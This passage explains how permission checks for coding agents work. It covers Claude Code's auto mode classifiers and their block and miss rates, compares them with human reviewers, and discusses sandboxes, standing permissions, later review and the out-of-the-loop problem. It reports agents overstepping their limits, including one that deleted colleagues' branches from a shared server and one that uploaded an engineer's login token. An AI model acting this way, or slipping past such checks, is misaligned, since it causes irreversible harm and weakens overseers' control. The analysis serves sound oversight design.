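In Claude Code's auto mode, software handles most approvals in place of the user. A fast check examines actions that could do damage, and a slower one re-examines whatever the fast check flags. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

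When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a mistaken block usually leads to a retry rather than an interruption. The software brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, an agent would have to attempt about 5,000 of them to reach 20 mistaken blocks.

Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on how many such actions a person would catch. That number varied widely across the experiments with human reviewers described earlier.

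| Reviewer | What the test contained | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overreaching actions | 83% |
| Anthropic's paid testers | One planted dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| People answering every prompt in a simulated day | 7 overreaching actions among 18 | 59.6% |
| Volunteers who saw a short description | 6 unsafe requests among 12 | 45.0% |
| Volunteers who saw the context, organised by consequences | 6 unsafe requests among 12 | 75.8% |

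Auto mode has the highest figure, but each test used different actions, and some may have been much easier to recognise than others. Anthropic also took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out cases that nobody noticed. A fair comparison would give the same actions to auto mode and to people in the middle of a normal working day.

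Auto mode is clearly better than switching off all prompts, which stops no action before it runs. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful review for high-stakes infrastructure. Most users probably fall between those two groups, but we can't tell where from the fact that users accept 93% of prompts.

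Software can also learn to predict what a particular person would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant should share in various situations, such as whether it should give a travel service their date of birth to book a flight. Their system gives a language model some of a person's earlier choices and combines the model's predictions with the choices of similar people.

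The system predicted 85.1% of choices correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of the person's earlier choices, and a record of one to four requests raised that by 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers counted only its confident predictions, but this left some choices unpredicted. An assistant could ask the person about those.

Even at 94.4% accuracy, about one confident prediction in 18 is wrong. An assistant that made 50 such decisions a day would get nearly three wrong, and some mistakes would do more harm than others. Withholding a date of birth delays a booking until the person supplies it, but nobody can reliably get back a medical record sent to the wrong company.

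Participants often allowed too much or too little, so a system that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

### Sandboxes, standing permissions and later review

Some permission requests become unnecessary if the agent cannot do much damage. A sandbox is an isolated environment from which a program can reach only certain files and services. The programmer can let an agent run any command in a sandbox that contains a copy of the project, because the worst it can do is ruin the copy. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the internet or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't prevent harm from bad code that the programmer later copies out and releases.

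With a standing permission, a programmer approves requests in advance, so a broadly written one lets more through. When someone turns on auto mode, Claude Code keeps narrow permissions, such as one to run a code formatter, but drops those that would allow almost any command, because they cover the commands that could do the most damage.

The programmer can also let the agent act, then review the result. Auto mode does this for edits within the project folder. It allows them without any check because people can inspect and reverse them using version control, software that records every change to the code.

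Suppose an agent makes 40 edits to fix a bug. Approving each edit separately, at 20 seconds each, would take the programmer about 13 minutes and interrupt them 40 times. Reviewing the finished change once might take ten minutes. If one fix in ten were bad enough that the programmer had to spend another 15 minutes undoing it and starting again, that would add a minute and a half on average. The single review would therefore save about two minutes and avoid 39 interruptions. These figures are invented, and the result depends mainly on how easily people can undo the work.

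Some incidents in Anthropic's internal log are harder to undo. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Reviewing the work afterwards would have revealed both problems but would not have prevented them.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Suitable control |
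|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in the project | Yes, with version control | Allow it and review the finished change |
| Running the project's tests | Usually | Standing permission, preferably in a sandbox |
| Deleting colleagues' work from a shared server | Only if someone has a copy | Ask first |
| Sending customer data to an outside company | No | Block it, or ask someone who can see the full context |

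Teams can make some actions easier to undo. An agent could move unwanted files to a holding folder for a week, or hold an email in the outbox for ten minutes before sending it. The programmer could then check these actions at a convenient time before the delay runs out.

### When people are rarely consulted

A team that combined all these methods might reduce the requests a programmer receives from 30 a day to one a week. When that request arrived, the programmer might have little idea what the agent had been doing. Automation researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

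Drone operators sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed them, and players of the airport-screening game missed most of the rarest items. Bainbridge's point about lost practice also applies here.

These findings come from drones, luggage and older kinds of automation, so they show that the risk is plausible for programmers but not how large it is. Good screening could offset part of the risk, because harmful requests would make up a larger share of those that remain.

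A programmer's slow response is not, by itself, a strong argument for asking more often. Thirty requests a day at 20 seconds each take 50 minutes over a five-day week. If the programmer instead got one request a week and, being out of practice, needed 15 minutes to understand it, they would still save 35 minutes. The 15 minutes matter if the agent is doing damage in the meantime, or if the programmer gives up trying to understand the request and approves it.

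When auto mode prompts someone after the twentieth block, that person may have to make sense of hours of work. If the agent is running unattended and can't prompt anyone, the software ends the session instead. That prevents a careless approval but may leave the task half finished.

Practice might keep people ready without bringing back all the interruptions. In the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people found more of the rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. A team could give each programmer ten practice requests a week, some of them harmful, and show the right answer after each. At 20 seconds each, these would take just over three minutes, and the programmer could do them between tasks.
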